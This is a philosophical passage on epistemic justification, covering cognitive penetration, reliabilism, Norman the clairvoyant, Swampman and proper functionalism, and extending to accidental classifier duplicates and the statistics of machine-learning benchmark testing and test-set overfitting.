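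Part of what is wrong is that the experience adds no evidence. In another of Siegel's cases, Jack has left an angry note, so Jill has good reason to think he is angry, with a probability of, say, 0.7. He will look angry to her whatever his expression, so his looking angry leaves the probability at 0.7. For the expert prospector, by contrast, the look of a pebble raises the probability that it is gold from 0.10 to 0.90.

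Siegel must have more than this in mind, because she treats Jill differently from someone whose experience is just as uninformative. Suppose a random jolt to the brain makes you seem to see a red cube. Dogmatists say that you are justified in believing that there is one, and they could say that Jill's belief has similarly jolted her. Siegel replies that some influences on experience are to some extent under a person's rational control. People hold a performer responsible for the vanity that makes neutral faces in the audience look approving, and a scientist responsible for clinging to a theory against the evidence, but nobody is responsible for a random jolt. She later proposed that an experience loses justifying force when it comes about in the way that an unjustified belief with the same content might. On that view, wishful seeing can't justify a belief that Jack is angry if wishful thinking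 can't.

Dogmatists could look for a defeater, some evidence that Jill has and ignores. A match between what she sees and what she already believed isn't enough, because people usually expect to see chairs when they enter a classroom, and seeing the chairs still justifies them in believing that the chairs are there. Perhaps the defeater is that she could notice that she has the experience *because* of her belief, but that would count against good influences too. If you remember how different some trees looked before you learned that they were eucalyptuses, you are still justified in believing that they are eucalyptuses now. And if Jill has forgotten her suspicion by the time they meet, she can't notice its influence.

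Researchers disagree about whether desires really influence perception. An article in The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Balcetis and Dunning told participants that a computer was about to show them an image. Some were told that if it showed a farm animal, they would judge a singing contest, but if it showed a marine animal, they would have to sing karaoke in front of judges and a camera. To make the karaoke seem worse, the researchers showed them a video of a man singing and dancing badly. Balcetis and Dunning think their studies support the view that desires affect perception. Arstila, in *Desires, magnitudes, and orectic penetration*, concludes that there are no convincing cases of desires altering perceptual experience. Siegel doesn't need to settle this, because Huemer claims that his principle holds in every possible world, so one possible counterexample would refute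 it.

### What the defenders of experience concede

Huemer replies with an example. Suppose you look in a refrigerator and seem to see a box of eggs and a gun. The appearance of the eggs is normal, but one of your mental states has produced the appearance of the gun, and you can't tell any difference between the two. If you believed the eggs were there but refused to believe the gun was, you would be irrational, because you could give no reason for treating them differently. Huemer concludes that you should believe the gun is there.

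His critics can accept the point about irrationality and still reject the conclusion. A person who believes without evidence that it will snow is committed to believing that it will snow or hail, since rejecting this would be incoherent, but she still has no good reason to believe that it will do either. Similarly, treating the gun and the eggs alike may be the only coherent option, even though only one of the two beliefs is justified.

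McGrath (2013), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, gives Huemer's side an answer to this. In the snow case, the later belief can inherit a fault because the initial belief can itself be reasonable or unreasonable. If an appearance can't be either, a belief based on it has no similar fault to inherit. Siegel thinks an experience can itself be irrational, so the refrigerator story won't persuade anyone who agrees with her about Jill.

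Huemer can also explain our uneasiness about Jill by saying that she has justification but lacks knowledge or warrant. That is a large concession, since he is then defending a different kind of merit. Markie objects that even this doesn't account for the difference between the prospectors. If a demon were deceiving both men, neither would know anything about the nugget, yet the novice would still seem worse off than the expert.

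Chris Tucker, another dogmatist, suggests that the novice is justified but blameworthy. To show that someone can be both, he imagines a man called Weirdo who begs a demon to deceive him and to erase the request from his memory. Weirdo is to blame for his misleading experiences, but his beliefs about the world seem as justified as those of any other victim of such a demon. This is plausible for Weirdo, but it doesn't help with a Jill who, because of some deficiency she was born with, could never have discovered that her belief affects what she sees. She is hard to blame, and seeing Jack's face still seems to add no support for her belief about him.

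Tucker, in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, admits that he sometimes has the intuition that a wishful prospector lacks even defeasible justification. He argues that rival theories fare no better. Some require a right to dismiss sceptical scenarios in addition to the experience, and others require coherence with the person's other beliefs, but a wishful prospector can meet both requirements. Tucker is right that neither requirement addresses the influence of the prospector's desire, but he acknowledges that little of what he says shows that the objection to dogmatism is mistaken.

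McGrath concedes the most. He thinks that cases like these refute Huemer's principle, even if it covers only perceptual appearances, and he proposes a narrower one. On his view, some appearances are receptive, meaning that the person simply has them, while others result from a step that resembles an inference. The nugget looks yellowish to the expert in a particular way and then, because of what he has learned, looks like gold. The same step between beliefs would be a good inference, so the second appearance can justify his belief. The novice goes from "yellowish" to "gold" because he wants it to be gold. That would be a bad inference, so his second appearance justifies nothing.

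McGrath's account gives the right results for the prospectors, but those results depend on where the desire or belief has its effect. Jack Lyons points out that Jill's suspicion might change how the lines of Jack's face look to her. She would then have a receptive appearance of a scowl and reasonably move from it to his looking angry. On McGrath's account she would be justified, although her suspicion is as much to blame as before. McGrath also gives up the idea that how things now look to a person is always enough to justify a belief, because he counts the steps by which she came to have an appearance, even if they took a fraction of a second and she could never become aware of them.

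### A desire that finds gold

The two prospectors differ both in reliability and in how they came to see gold in the pan. To separate these differences, suppose that whenever the novice's desire makes him see gold, gold is there. Tucker uses a case of this kind against reliabilists, who apparently have to accept that wishful beliefs are justified if they happen to be reliably true.

Much depends on why he is right, and he may just have been lucky. Suppose his craving comes at random and has coincided with a real nugget all three times so far. The chance of three successes in a row was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. His record is perfect, but his reliability over the pebbles in the river is still 0.10, so a reliabilist can reject his beliefs.

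Or he may have moved to a stream where every yellowish pebble is gold. He is now right every time and finds more gold than the expert, who overlooks one nugget in ten. A reliabilist must accept his beliefs if she measures his reliability in this stream, but not if she measures it across rivers in general.

Neither story separates origin from reliability very well, because the novice would stop being right if his luck ran out or he moved to another river. Suppose instead that a chance mutation has made him sensitive to gold. Some feature of real gold, which he couldn't describe, arouses his craving, and the craving makes the nugget look like gold to him. Other yellowish stones don't arouse it. He would be right in any river, and he has no reason to suspect that desire affects what he sees.

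The novice's desire for gold now helps him detect it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for Lyons, a mental state's influence on perception is bad when it makes us less sensitive to our surroundings. Lyons allows that even an unjustified fear of snakes may make someone better at spotting them. By that standard, the novice's desire is harmless. Siegel's comparison with wishful thinking is less helpful here. Most wishful beliefs are unjustified, but people who judge them so are thinking of wishes that are insensitive to the facts, and the novice's desire responds to gold.

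The objection to desire itself therefore looks weak when the desire is a good guide. The novice's case is still odd because he acquired his ability by accident and is unaware of it. Philosophers have mostly discussed that oddity through examples of clairvoyance.

### Norman's accurate guesses

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York. Norman has no evidence for this belief or for his being clairvoyant. BonJour used the case to argue that reliability isn't enough for justification. A reliabilist can answer that Norman ought to be suspicious of a belief that arrives out of nowhere, and that this defeats his justification for it.

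Graham (2014), in *Against Inferential Reliabilism*, changes the story to block this answer. In his version, Norman is four years old. A random mutation or a surgical prank has given him hidden sensors that pick up waves the President emits. The sensors reliably give him true beliefs about where the President is, but nothing in his experience accompanies these beliefs, and they don't strike him as strange. If someone asked him why he held one, he might say his uncle must have told him. He never does anything with these beliefs or finds out that they are true. Graham reports that nearly everyone, including leading reliabilists, thinks Norman's beliefs are unjustified.

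The table compares Norman with the prospectors. The last column adds Lyons's condition that an ability must develop through learning and innate constraints.

| Believer | Reliable? | Does it appear so to him? | Dogmatism | Simple reliabilism | Reliability with Lyons's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prospector | Yes | Yes | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Ordinary novice | No | Yes | Justified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
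| Novice with the mutation | Yes | Yes | Justified | Justified | Unjustified |
| Norman | Yes | No | Unjustified | Justified | Unjustified |

Dogmatists count the ordinary novice's belief as justified and Norman's as unjustified, while simple reliabilists do the opposite. Most people intuitively judge both beliefs unjustified, so neither theory matches their intuitions.

Burge can't reject Norman for lacking conscious experience, because he accepts that Nell can have knowledge without it. Norman also isn't right by accident on a given day, since his sensors respond to the President by a regular physical process. But his concepts of the President and New York came from ordinary life, and the mutation contributed nothing to them. So, unlike the reliability of Nell's vision, the mutation's reliability isn't part of what gave the beliefs their content. If surgeons installed the sensors, Burge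 could also treat them like the truth-finding machine, which he doesn't count as part of its user's competence.

This explains why Norman lacks *perceptual* entitlement. It is less clear whether he lacks warrant altogether, since Burge sets looser standards for some non-perceptual beliefs. The same doubt applies to the novice with the mutation, because vision itself may not represent gold.

### Lyons's condition

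Lyons starts with beliefs that obviously need support. A mutation that reliably causes someone to believe that bats are more closely related to primates than to rodents doesn't by itself justify that belief. Other beliefs, such as that there is a cup on the table, need no argument. Lyons calls these basic and says that they come from primal systems. Besides meeting the developmental condition, a primal system must not involve a train of reasoning that the believer can introspect. If such a system is reliable and doesn't work from other beliefs, its outputs are justified unless something defeats them. Norman's clairvoyance appeared overnight, so it isn't primal, and his belief about the President would need evidence that he doesn't have.

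This seems to explain Norman's failure as a lack of supporting evidence, but Graham shows that it can't be the whole explanation. In Graham's example, a girl called Normala sees that a surface is round and is justified in believing so. A mutation then takes this belief as its input and reliably produces a true belief about where the President is. That second belief has a justified premise, but it seems no better than Norman's. Another child, Norbert, has a mutation that gives him true beliefs about round surfaces without visual experience. Beliefs about round surfaces ordinarily need no evidence. Lyons's theory counts against both children because of how their abilities arose. The result in both cases therefore depends on the theory's developmental condition, which needs a defence of its own.

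Lyons supports it with examples. Alongside Norman, he describes Nyrmoon, whose whole species is clairvoyant. Its members have special organs for it, and their clairvoyance develops in childhood much as human sight does. Most people will agree with Lyons that Nyrmoon's clairvoyant beliefs are justified. But Nyrmoon and Norman differ in many ways, and we can't tell from these examples which difference matters.

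Graham tests the condition with one more child. Norco has the same mutation as Norman, but he got it before birth, perhaps only seconds before, and it lay dormant until the day Norman's appeared. From that day the two boys could be physically alike. Norco's ability is innate, so he meets Lyons's condition, and Lyons has said of such a case that being the first of one's line makes no difference to whether one is justified. It is very hard to believe that Norco is justified and Norman isn't just because Norco's random mutation happened a few years earlier. As Lyons states it, the condition looks made to fit the original example.

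Graham offers a better reason to care about learning and evolution, though only as a possible explanation or a step towards one. Both work by feedback. Human eyes have persisted because they gave our ancestors mostly accurate beliefs, which helped them to survive. Someone learning a skill makes mistakes, discovers them, and adjusts. In each case the ability exists partly *because* it is reliable, so its reliability is no accident. Norman and Norco fail this test. Nyrmoon passes, and so does the expert prospector if he corrected his early mistakes when stones he took for gold turned out to be something else.

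This is a principle and not just a list of approved origins, and it doesn't depend on whether an ability is inborn. Unlike Lyons's condition, it also allows an ability that arose by chance to acquire the right sort of history later. Suppose the novice with the mutation sells his finds and keeps trusting his eye because the buyers keep paying. On Graham's principle, he has the right sort of history after enough sales, since his ability now persists because it works.

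The sales also give him ordinary evidence that he is good at finding gold, and a dogmatist or an output-based theorist can say that this evidence improved his position. To isolate the effect of history, we have to suppose that he later forgets every sale but keeps the habit of trusting his eye. Another man has the same mutation and the same habit but has never sold a stone. The two men are equally reliable and equally confident, and neither can say why. Graham's principle still favours the man who made the sales, because feedback explains why he has the habit. But the intuition that was so strong about Norman is much weaker here, and much of its original strength may have come from Norman's complete isolation from anything that could have corrected him.

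## Exact duplicates that have no history

Norman and the prospector with the mutation each gained one ability by accident. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson published a thought experiment in which an accident creates a whole person. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

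Davidson thought there was a difference all the same. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and his words mean nothing, because he never learned them. But Davidson thought that, with time, Swampman could have enough dealings with people and things to speak and think about them.

### Does Swampman perceive anything?

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) distinguishes Swampman's lack of a personal past, which concerned Davidson, from his lack of ancestors, which concerns her more. On her view, human eyes and brains have functions because earlier ones did the same things and so helped our ancestors survive. Nothing in Swampman's head is there for any such reason. If his brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking. He therefore uses it neither correctly nor incorrectly, and she concludes that he doesn't think at all.

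We might instead infer what Swampman's states represent from what would cause them. Millikan objects that the answer depends on which circumstances we consider. Suppose, with invented figures, that in open fields one of his visual states is caused by real rabbits 95 per cent of the time and by mechanical rabbits the rest of the time. In a theme park, the figures are reversed. If the state represents real rabbits, it is right 95 per cent of the time in the fields and 5 per cent of the time in the park, and the reverse holds if it represents mechanical ones. We could favour the fields for Davidson if he learned about rabbits there, but Swampman hasn't learned about rabbits anywhere. The circumstances we choose therefore affect both what counts as a correct output and how many outputs are correct.

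His actual encounters after the lightning wouldn't settle the matter either. He might mistake the sister of Davidson's wife for the wife and never find out, and he might never come across molybdenum.

Perhaps this is only a dispute about the word "think". In ordinary people, the right ancestry, upbringing and brain structure occur together, so nobody has had to decide which of them the word requires. Millikan answers that the sciences need kinds whose members resemble one another for a reason. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copied genes. No such process connects Swampman with humans in general. We can predict that he has a salivation reflex only because Davidson, being human, probably has one and Swampman is his duplicate.

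This shows that human psychology doesn't cover Swampman directly, but it doesn't show that he has no thoughts, because we could infer Swampman's thoughts from Davidson's in the same indirect way. To block that inference, she has to show that thinking, unlike salivating, requires a history. Her argument about the rabbits is therefore more important than her argument about kinds.

Many philosophers find her conclusion incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who favour naturalistic theories of mind. Swampman was their main reason for rejecting theories that base mental content on biological function. But Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, says the consensus in the philosophy of mind is that Swampman at first has no states with determinate content. Burge's account has the same result, since Swampman has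 no past relations with red or round things.

### Is he reliable?

If Swampman's states represent nothing, they can't be right or wrong, so his reliability is undefined and he has no beliefs that could be warranted. To go further, we have to suppose that his states have the same kind of content as Davidson's from the start.

On that supposition, Swampman's eyesight is as reliable as Davidson's, because both men would form the same beliefs about whatever was put in front of them. His memory is less reliable. Suppose Davidson has 1,000 memories of his own life and 950 are accurate. Swampman has 1,000 matching memories, but none is accurate. His thought "I wrote that article," for example, is about Swampman, who didn't write it. As with the two robin classifiers, matching outputs have different standards of correctness.

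Swampman also believes, correctly, that Paris is in France. But Davidson learned this, whereas Swampman got the belief from a bolt of lightning, and Graham points out that cosmic accident isn't a reliable way of forming beliefs. Goldman's 1979 theory gives the same result, because Swampman had no earlier belief for his memory to preserve. It also gives that result for every conclusion that Davidson reached by reasoning. Even if Swampman comes into existence believing that there is a red ball in front of him, that belief doesn't come from seeing the ball, because no light from it has reached his eyes yet.

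A process reliabilist therefore has to deny that Swampman's beliefs are justified at the moment he appears. On an output-based view, his beliefs about geography could still be justified, since they are as accurate as Davidson's. Philosophers who use Swampman to show that history is irrelevant have to consider a slightly later moment, when he looks at the ball and forms a new belief about it.

### Functions and design plans

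Proper functionalism is the view that a belief has warrant only if it comes from faculties that are working as they are supposed to and have the job of producing true beliefs. In the best-known version, which Graham sets out, Alvin Plantinga requires that:

- the believer's faculties are working properly;
- they are in the kind of environment that suits them;
- the part of their design plan that governs the belief aims at truth;
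- beliefs that they produce in these conditions are very likely to be true.

A design plan specifies how something is supposed to work. Plantinga officially allows it to come from God or evolution, although he later argues that natural selection alone can't produce functions. He also added a condition to exclude lucky successes, such as reading the right time from a stopped clock.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* discusses a ranger who seems to hear a wind-chime because of a cognitive malfunction. His belief lacks warrant, although nothing seems wrong to him. Plantinga attributes this to the malfunction, but a reliabilist can attribute it to the lack of any reliable connection between what the ranger seems to hear and the wind. A believer who is reliable but has no proper function would be a better test of the two explanations, and Swampman appears to be one.

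Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham hold a selected-effects theory of function, on which a trait has the function of doing something if its ancestors did it and selection for doing it helps explain why the trait now exists. For example, if beetles on brown trees are brown because birds ate the green ones and overlooked the brown ones, their colour has the function of camouflage.

Something can acquire a function without succeeding often. A heart must pump blood all the time, but Graham notes that sperm need to fertilise an egg only about once in a billion attempts. He therefore requires a belief-forming process to have the function of producing true beliefs *reliably*. The process must have survived because it often produced true beliefs, not just because a few of them were valuable. The rabbit's alarm, which is useful even if it is usually false, would fail this requirement.

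### Keeping warrant in the vat

Graham (2019), in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, agrees with Burge that someone whose brain has just been put in a vat keeps her warrant, but isn't satisfied with Burge's appeal to the normal environment. As Graham reconstructs the argument, warrant survives an occasional mistake caused by strange surroundings, such as odd lighting, and there is no principled difference between occasional and constant mistakes of this kind.

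A critic can resist this by saying that warrant is compatible with mistakes that normal eyes make in normal surroundings, but not with mistakes due to abnormal surroundings. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, lines of equal length look unequal because of shortcuts that make vision efficient. On the critic's view, she loses her warrant in the vat even though her eyesight was reliable where it acquired its content.

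Graham bases his own explanation on function. A process functions normally if it works the way it did when its successes led to its survival. If it survived because it was reliably right, we can't describe its normal functioning without mentioning reliable truth. Graham says that normal functioning then "encodes" getting things right. He imagines surgeons removing a heart and running orange juice through it. The heart may still be beating as it should, by a standard that comes from pumping blood. Similarly, a visual system in a vat can meet a standard that comes from forming true beliefs.

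Graham's account differs from Burge's in what guarantees reliability. Burge has to require reliability separately, because having content doesn't ensure it. On Graham's account, a process with the function of being reliably right must have been reliable in the conditions that gave it that function. They also mean different things by "function". Graham and Pedersen (2020) explain in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* that Burge thinks the function of belief is truth, and that this function is representational, not biological.

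Graham's explanation doesn't fully answer the critic, who can object that meeting a standard derived from past success doesn't lead to truth in a vat. But Graham distinguishes several grades of warrant. The lowest requires normal functioning and reliability in normal conditions, and the next also requires that the believer be in those conditions now. The woman in the vat keeps the lowest grade but loses the next. So the critic is right that she has lost something connected with truth, but Graham can still say that she has the lowest grade of warrant, which a person with damaged eyesight lacks.

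### The Swampman objection

In 1993 Ernest Sosa turned Davidson's example against Plantinga. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. If proper functionalism is true, a belief has warrant only if faculties with a proper function produce it.
2. Swampman's faculties have no proper function, because nobody designed them and they did not evolve.
3. So, if proper functionalism is true, none of Swampman's beliefs has warrant.
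4. But Swampman could have warranted beliefs.
5. Proper functionalism is therefore false.

Sosa was careful about the timing in the fourth premise. Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* quotes him as saying that Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away".

Plantinga questioned whether Swampman is possible. According to *Plantinga, Sosa, and the Swampman*, he added that we would ascribe functions to Swampman anyway. Millikan discusses the question of possibility playfully. Biologists tell her that large organic molecules won't form just because the right pieces collide. If Swampman instead formed because every molecule from a decaying body reversed its motion, he would run backwards, and his digestive system would produce hamburgers that grew fresher.

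Even if the chemistry is doubtful, the objection can be made with other examples. Laurence BonJour imagines Frank, whose faculties arise by chance but are just like ours. Frank gets an education and a demanding job, and eventually seems to make important contributions to human knowledge. It would be strange to deny that he knew anything just because of how his faculties arose.

### Billy and Zork

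Boyce and Moon attack the reason for accepting the fourth premise. Michael Bergmann argued that people think Swampman's beliefs are justified only to the extent that they think his faculties are working properly. Boyce and Moon reply that even if you remind yourself that Swampman's heart and lungs have no function, he still seems to know things when you picture him walking and talking. They think this is because people assume that if one person's belief has warrant, so does the same belief in anyone else who forms it in the same way in a similar environment.

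Boyce and Moon use research on infants to construct a counterexample. Four-month-olds can predict where a moving object will reappear from behind a barrier, some six-month-olds reach for hidden objects, and nine-month-olds search for missing ones. They conclude that infants know, without learning it, that hidden objects still exist. But this way of forming beliefs is reliable only because objects on Earth don't vanish when people stop looking at them.

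Boyce and Moon discuss an infant called Billy who, because of a genetic defect, believes that a red ball ceases to exist whenever it goes behind a screen. In one laboratory he happens to be right, because a hidden laser destroys each red ball as soon as it is out of sight. Boyce and Moon judge that Billy still doesn't know that the ball is gone, because his belief is true by accident.

Zork is an alien infant on a planet where red spheres pop into existence and disappear as soon as an observer stops watching them. Members of his species naturally believe that a hidden red sphere is gone, and Zork knows this as well as a human infant knows that a hidden ball still exists. Aliens then take Billy to Zork's planet, where both infants watch the same sphere go behind a screen. They form the same belief through physically identical processes. If Zork knows that the sphere is gone and Billy doesn't,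 the principle is false.

The experiments are good evidence for this argument's claim that ordinary infants keep track of hidden objects, but they don't establish whether Billy has knowledge on Zork's planet. A simple reliabilist can say that he does, since he forms the belief in a way that is reliable there. Anyone who feels that Norman lacks knowledge will probably feel the same about Billy, but that feeling comes from philosophical reflection, not developmental psychology.

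Billy also differs from Swampman because his faculties are malfunctioning, and Swampman can't malfunction if he has no functions. We could therefore restrict the principle to believers who aren't malfunctioning, and it would still support warrant for Swampman. Boyce and Moon could reply that the restricted principle already gives proper function a role. It does, but it implies only that a malfunction can destroy warrant, while proper functionalism also claims that warrant needs a function.

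Even malfunctions may not always be harmful. Richard Feldman imagines a creature called Igor, whose designers forget to make him check several examples before generalising. A brain lesion then causes him to check them, so he reasons well although he isn't working as designed. In *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, Moon and Boyce (2023) treat both Swampman and malfunctions that increase reliability as major objections to the view, and accept that some malfunctions are compatible with warrant.

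### How soon could Swampman acquire functions?

Graham rejects the second premise, at least once Swampman has been alive for a while. He draws on Justin Garson's theory that selection can give a trait a function by preserving it, even if the trait never reproduces. The brain keeps some neurons because of what they do and prunes others, and a learner keeps the behaviour that works. Both processes could happen in Swampman, so his faculties could acquire functions during his lifetime.

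But selection needs alternatives, and there may be none if Swampman's eyesight works perfectly from the start and nothing competes with it. For this and other reasons, the organisational theory, which Graham now prefers, fits better. It applies to living things and other systems that maintain themselves through the work of their parts. A part has the function of doing something if doing it has helped to maintain the whole system, and the part is still there partly because of that help.

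Suppose Swampman sees deep water and walks around it. His eyesight has helped keep him alive, and his living body maintains his eyes. After enough episodes like this, his eyesight has a function on Graham's theory. His heart would acquire one sooner, because he can't survive for long without it. The theory is still historical, because it requires Swampman to have a past, even if only a short one, though not ancestors or rival ways of seeing.

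The organisational theory needs the same restriction as the selected-effects theory, since a false alarm can also keep someone alive. It has to require that Swampman's eyesight helped him *by* being reliably accurate, which seems likely for seeing the edge of a swamp.

A difficulty remains for the short period before his faculties have functions. Suppose Swampman sees a red ball ten seconds after the lightning and another a month later. If both experiences represent a red ball, and his eyes work the same way each time, it is hard to see why only the later belief should have warrant. Shortening the waiting period reduces the number of awkward cases but also makes the requirement look less important.

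Graham replies that Swampman would also need time to acquire mental content. The regular dealings with the world that give him perceptions and beliefs would also give his faculties their functions, so he would never have beliefs while his faculties lacked functions. This is a good reply if content depends on history, but not for someone who thinks Swampman sees the first ball just as Davidson would have seen it. For that person, the ten-second belief remains a counterexample, although a much less dramatic one than Frank's whole career.

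Defining a function as whatever a part is now disposed to do would avoid the delay, since Swampman's eyes would have functions immediately. But it would lose the difference between performing a function badly and not having that function. A badly diseased heart isn't disposed to pump blood, so under this definition pumping isn't its function, yet we still want to say that it is supposed to pump. The definition also makes rolling downhill a function of a rock, which isn't supposed to do anything.

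### The duplicate classifier

The accidental twin of the bird classifier resembles Swampman because an electrical fault produced it. Suppose an engineer also copies the trained file to a new computer because it sorts birds well. All three files contain the same settings and give the same labels. Unlike the twin, the engineer's copy has those settings because training kept adjustments that reduced mistakes. It inherits this history much as an animal inherits copied genes, so it also inherits the function of sorting birds.

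The difference shows up when something goes wrong. Suppose a disk error changes the same few bits in the engineer's copy and in the accidental twin, so both now label every wren "robin". The copy is a damaged bird classifier, and restoring the bits would repair it. The twin was never supposed to label wrens correctly, so it has only changed from one accidental pattern of bits into another.

A user could later give the twin a job. Graham accepts that people can assign functions to things they make, and this extends naturally to things they find, like a stone used as a doorstop. But an assigned function doesn't guarantee reliability. If an airport used the twin to search luggage for weapons, the twin would have that function and be useless at it. If a warden tried several files at a garden feeder and kept the twin because its labels were usually right, its survival would depend on its reliability,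 so it would also have a function on Garson's theory.

The table shows whether, on each view, a label at the feeder gives its reader warrant. It assumes that the file's labels are correct 92 per cent of the time there, that this is reliable enough, and that the reader knows nothing about the file's origin. Most of these views are about a believer's own faculties, so applying them to software requires some extrapolation.

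| View | Trained file | Deliberate copy | Accidental twin when new | Accidental twin that the warden kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple process reliabilism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present-state view | Depends on the reader's mind | Same as for the trained file | Same as for the trained file | Same as for the trained file |
| Plantinga's design plan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if adopting it counts as design |
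| Selected functions, including Garson's | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Organisational functions alone | No | No | No | No |
| Burge's normal environment | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, once use gives its labels content |

On the organisational theory, none of the files has a function, because none maintains itself. It would be absurd to say the same of instruments, yet a thermometer doesn't maintain itself either. Someone who applies the theory to living believers therefore needs to treat their tools' functions as assigned or selected. Graham allows that an android could have functions of its own if it were a self-organising system.

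The row for Burge depends on the assumption that labels get their content from the file's past. If the reader supplies the meaning instead, the new twin's labels mean the same as the trained file's, and the case against the twin has to rest on its lack of a function. That case looks weaker here than it did for Norman. A reader who gets "wren" from the twin has the same evidence as one who gets it from the trained file, and her label is just as likely to be right. A proper functionalist can reply that warrant often depends on facts that a believer can't discover by reflection. Reliability is also such a fact, but the reader could investigate it by testing the file on more photographs. No such test could show whether the file came from training or from an electrical fault.

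## What testing a system's outputs can show

A reader can test the accidental twin to decide whether to trust its labels. Suppose she takes 10,000 new photographs at the feeder, identifies the birds herself, and finds that the file labels 9,200 of them correctly. She can work out how far its reliability at the feeder is likely to be from 92 per cent without knowing whether someone trained the file or an electrical fault produced it, because the calculation is the same either way. This is the strongest case for the output-based view.

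Machine-learning researchers already judge models largely by their outputs. They divide their examples into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which they keep back. "Anything goes on the training set," as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it, and researchers then rank the models by their scores on the test set. A shared test of this kind is called a benchmark. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new method now depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier score on a benchmark.

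### A bound that leaves out the past

Let R be the file's reliability at the feeder, and let M be the share of n test photographs that it labels correctly. If the file doesn't change and each photograph is an independent draw from the feeder distribution, a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart M and R are likely to be. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use it in a form on which the probability of a gap of τ or more is at most

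2e^(−2τ²n).

The reader sets this expression equal to 0.05, which gives τ = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 0.014 when n = 10,000. She can then be 95 per cent confident that the file's reliability is within 1.4 percentage points of 92 per cent, because at most one test set in twenty would give a score further than that from the true figure. The earlier tester, who used 200 photographs, has to allow for a gap of 9.6 points, and halving any gap takes four times as many photographs.

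The formula has no term for how the file works or where it came from, so the same bound holds for the trained file, the engineer's copy and the accidental twin. It would also hold for Norman's beliefs about the President if someone checked a random sample of them.

Almost all files produced by electrical faults are useless, so a good score on a short test is more likely to be luck if the file came from a fault than if it was trained. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten trained files and one in a million accidental files are right 92 per cent of the time, and that all the others guess between "robin" and "wren". A good file has a probability of 0.43 of labelling ten photographs correctly, and a guessing file has a probability of about 0.001. After ten correct labels, the tester should be more than 99.9 per cent sure that a trained file is good, but the chance that an accidental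 file is good is still only about 1 in 2,250.

But if the file goes on to get 92 out of 100 right, that result is about 10^18 times more likely from a good file than from a guessing one. The tester should then be practically certain that even the accidental file is good. The file's history, which mattered after ten photographs, now makes almost no difference to what she should believe.

The bound holds under two conditions. The photographs must come from the distribution that the tester cares about, so a test at the feeder doesn't show how well the file would do in the wood. The file must also be independent of the particular photographs in the test, and whether it is depends on how the file and the test were made.

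### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose one warden has a single file and tests it on 10,000 photographs, where it scores 93 per cent. Another warden tests 1,000 files on the same photographs and keeps the best, which also scores 93 per cent and happens to be identical to the first warden's file.

The second warden chose the file with the best score out of 1,000, so she has to allow for the chance that its score was high by luck. With 1,000 files, the probability that at least one score is wrong by τ or more is at most 1,000 times the earlier bound. Setting 1,000 × 2e^(−2τ²n) equal to 0.05 gives a τ of about 0.023. She can therefore conclude only that her file is at least 90.7 per cent reliable, while the first warden can conclude that his is at least 91.6 per cent reliable. The two files are identical and so equally reliable, but the same score is weaker evidence of reliability when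 the file was selected as the best of 1,000.

On Garson's theory, a warden who kept the accidental twin because of its good labels gave it a function. The same selection makes the file's score on those photographs a slightly worse guide to its accuracy on others. The second warden can correct for this by testing her chosen file on 10,000 new photographs, which brings the bound back to 1.4 points. If she instead threw away the other 999 files and forgot them, nobody could tell from the winning file and its score that the wider bound applied.

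### Designing a model after seeing the scores

Dwork and colleagues point out that this correction is easy only if the tester could have listed all the models before looking at the test set. In practice, researchers often look at a score, change their model and test it again on the same examples.

A test can badly overstate a classifier's accuracy if the test photographs were also used to build it. In an extreme example, a warden has 1,000 files, each of which assigns "robin" or "wren" to every photograph at random. She tests them all on the same 10,000 photographs and reverses the labels of every file that got fewer than half right. The files now beat chance on those photographs by about 0.4 of a percentage point on average. She then combines them into a new classifier that takes their majority vote. The small advantages add up, so the new classifier gets about 60 per cent of the test photographs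 right, but it still gets only half of new photographs right.

The warden has tested 1,001 classifiers. A bound corrected for that number still allows a gap of only about 2.3 points, but the actual gap is ten. The correction fails because she built the last classifier from the test results. Dwork and colleagues show how to repair the bound by counting what a researcher could have learned from the test set. The warden used 1,000 yes-or-no answers, one for each file, so she could have ended up with any of 2^1000 different votes. A bound that allows for all of them is about 19 points wide, which covers the actual gap. The less a researcher learns about the test set, the narrower the bound can be.

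They also designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which checks for overfitting while limiting what a researcher learns about the test set. A model overfits when it fits accidental features of particular examples that won't recur in new ones. The researcher never sees the test set. When she proposes a model, the algorithm compares the model's scores on the training and test sets. If the scores are close, she gets only the training score. If they are far apart, she gets the test score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, she gets no more answers. A large test set can safely check an enormous number of models this way, provided that few of them overfit.

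Ordinary reuse of a test set may do less harm than the example suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors repeatedly checked their models against one held-out set, and the organisers used a second set, only once, to decide the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting, perhaps because most competitors were trying to solve the problem rather than exploit chance errors in the scores.

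### Problems the model has already seen

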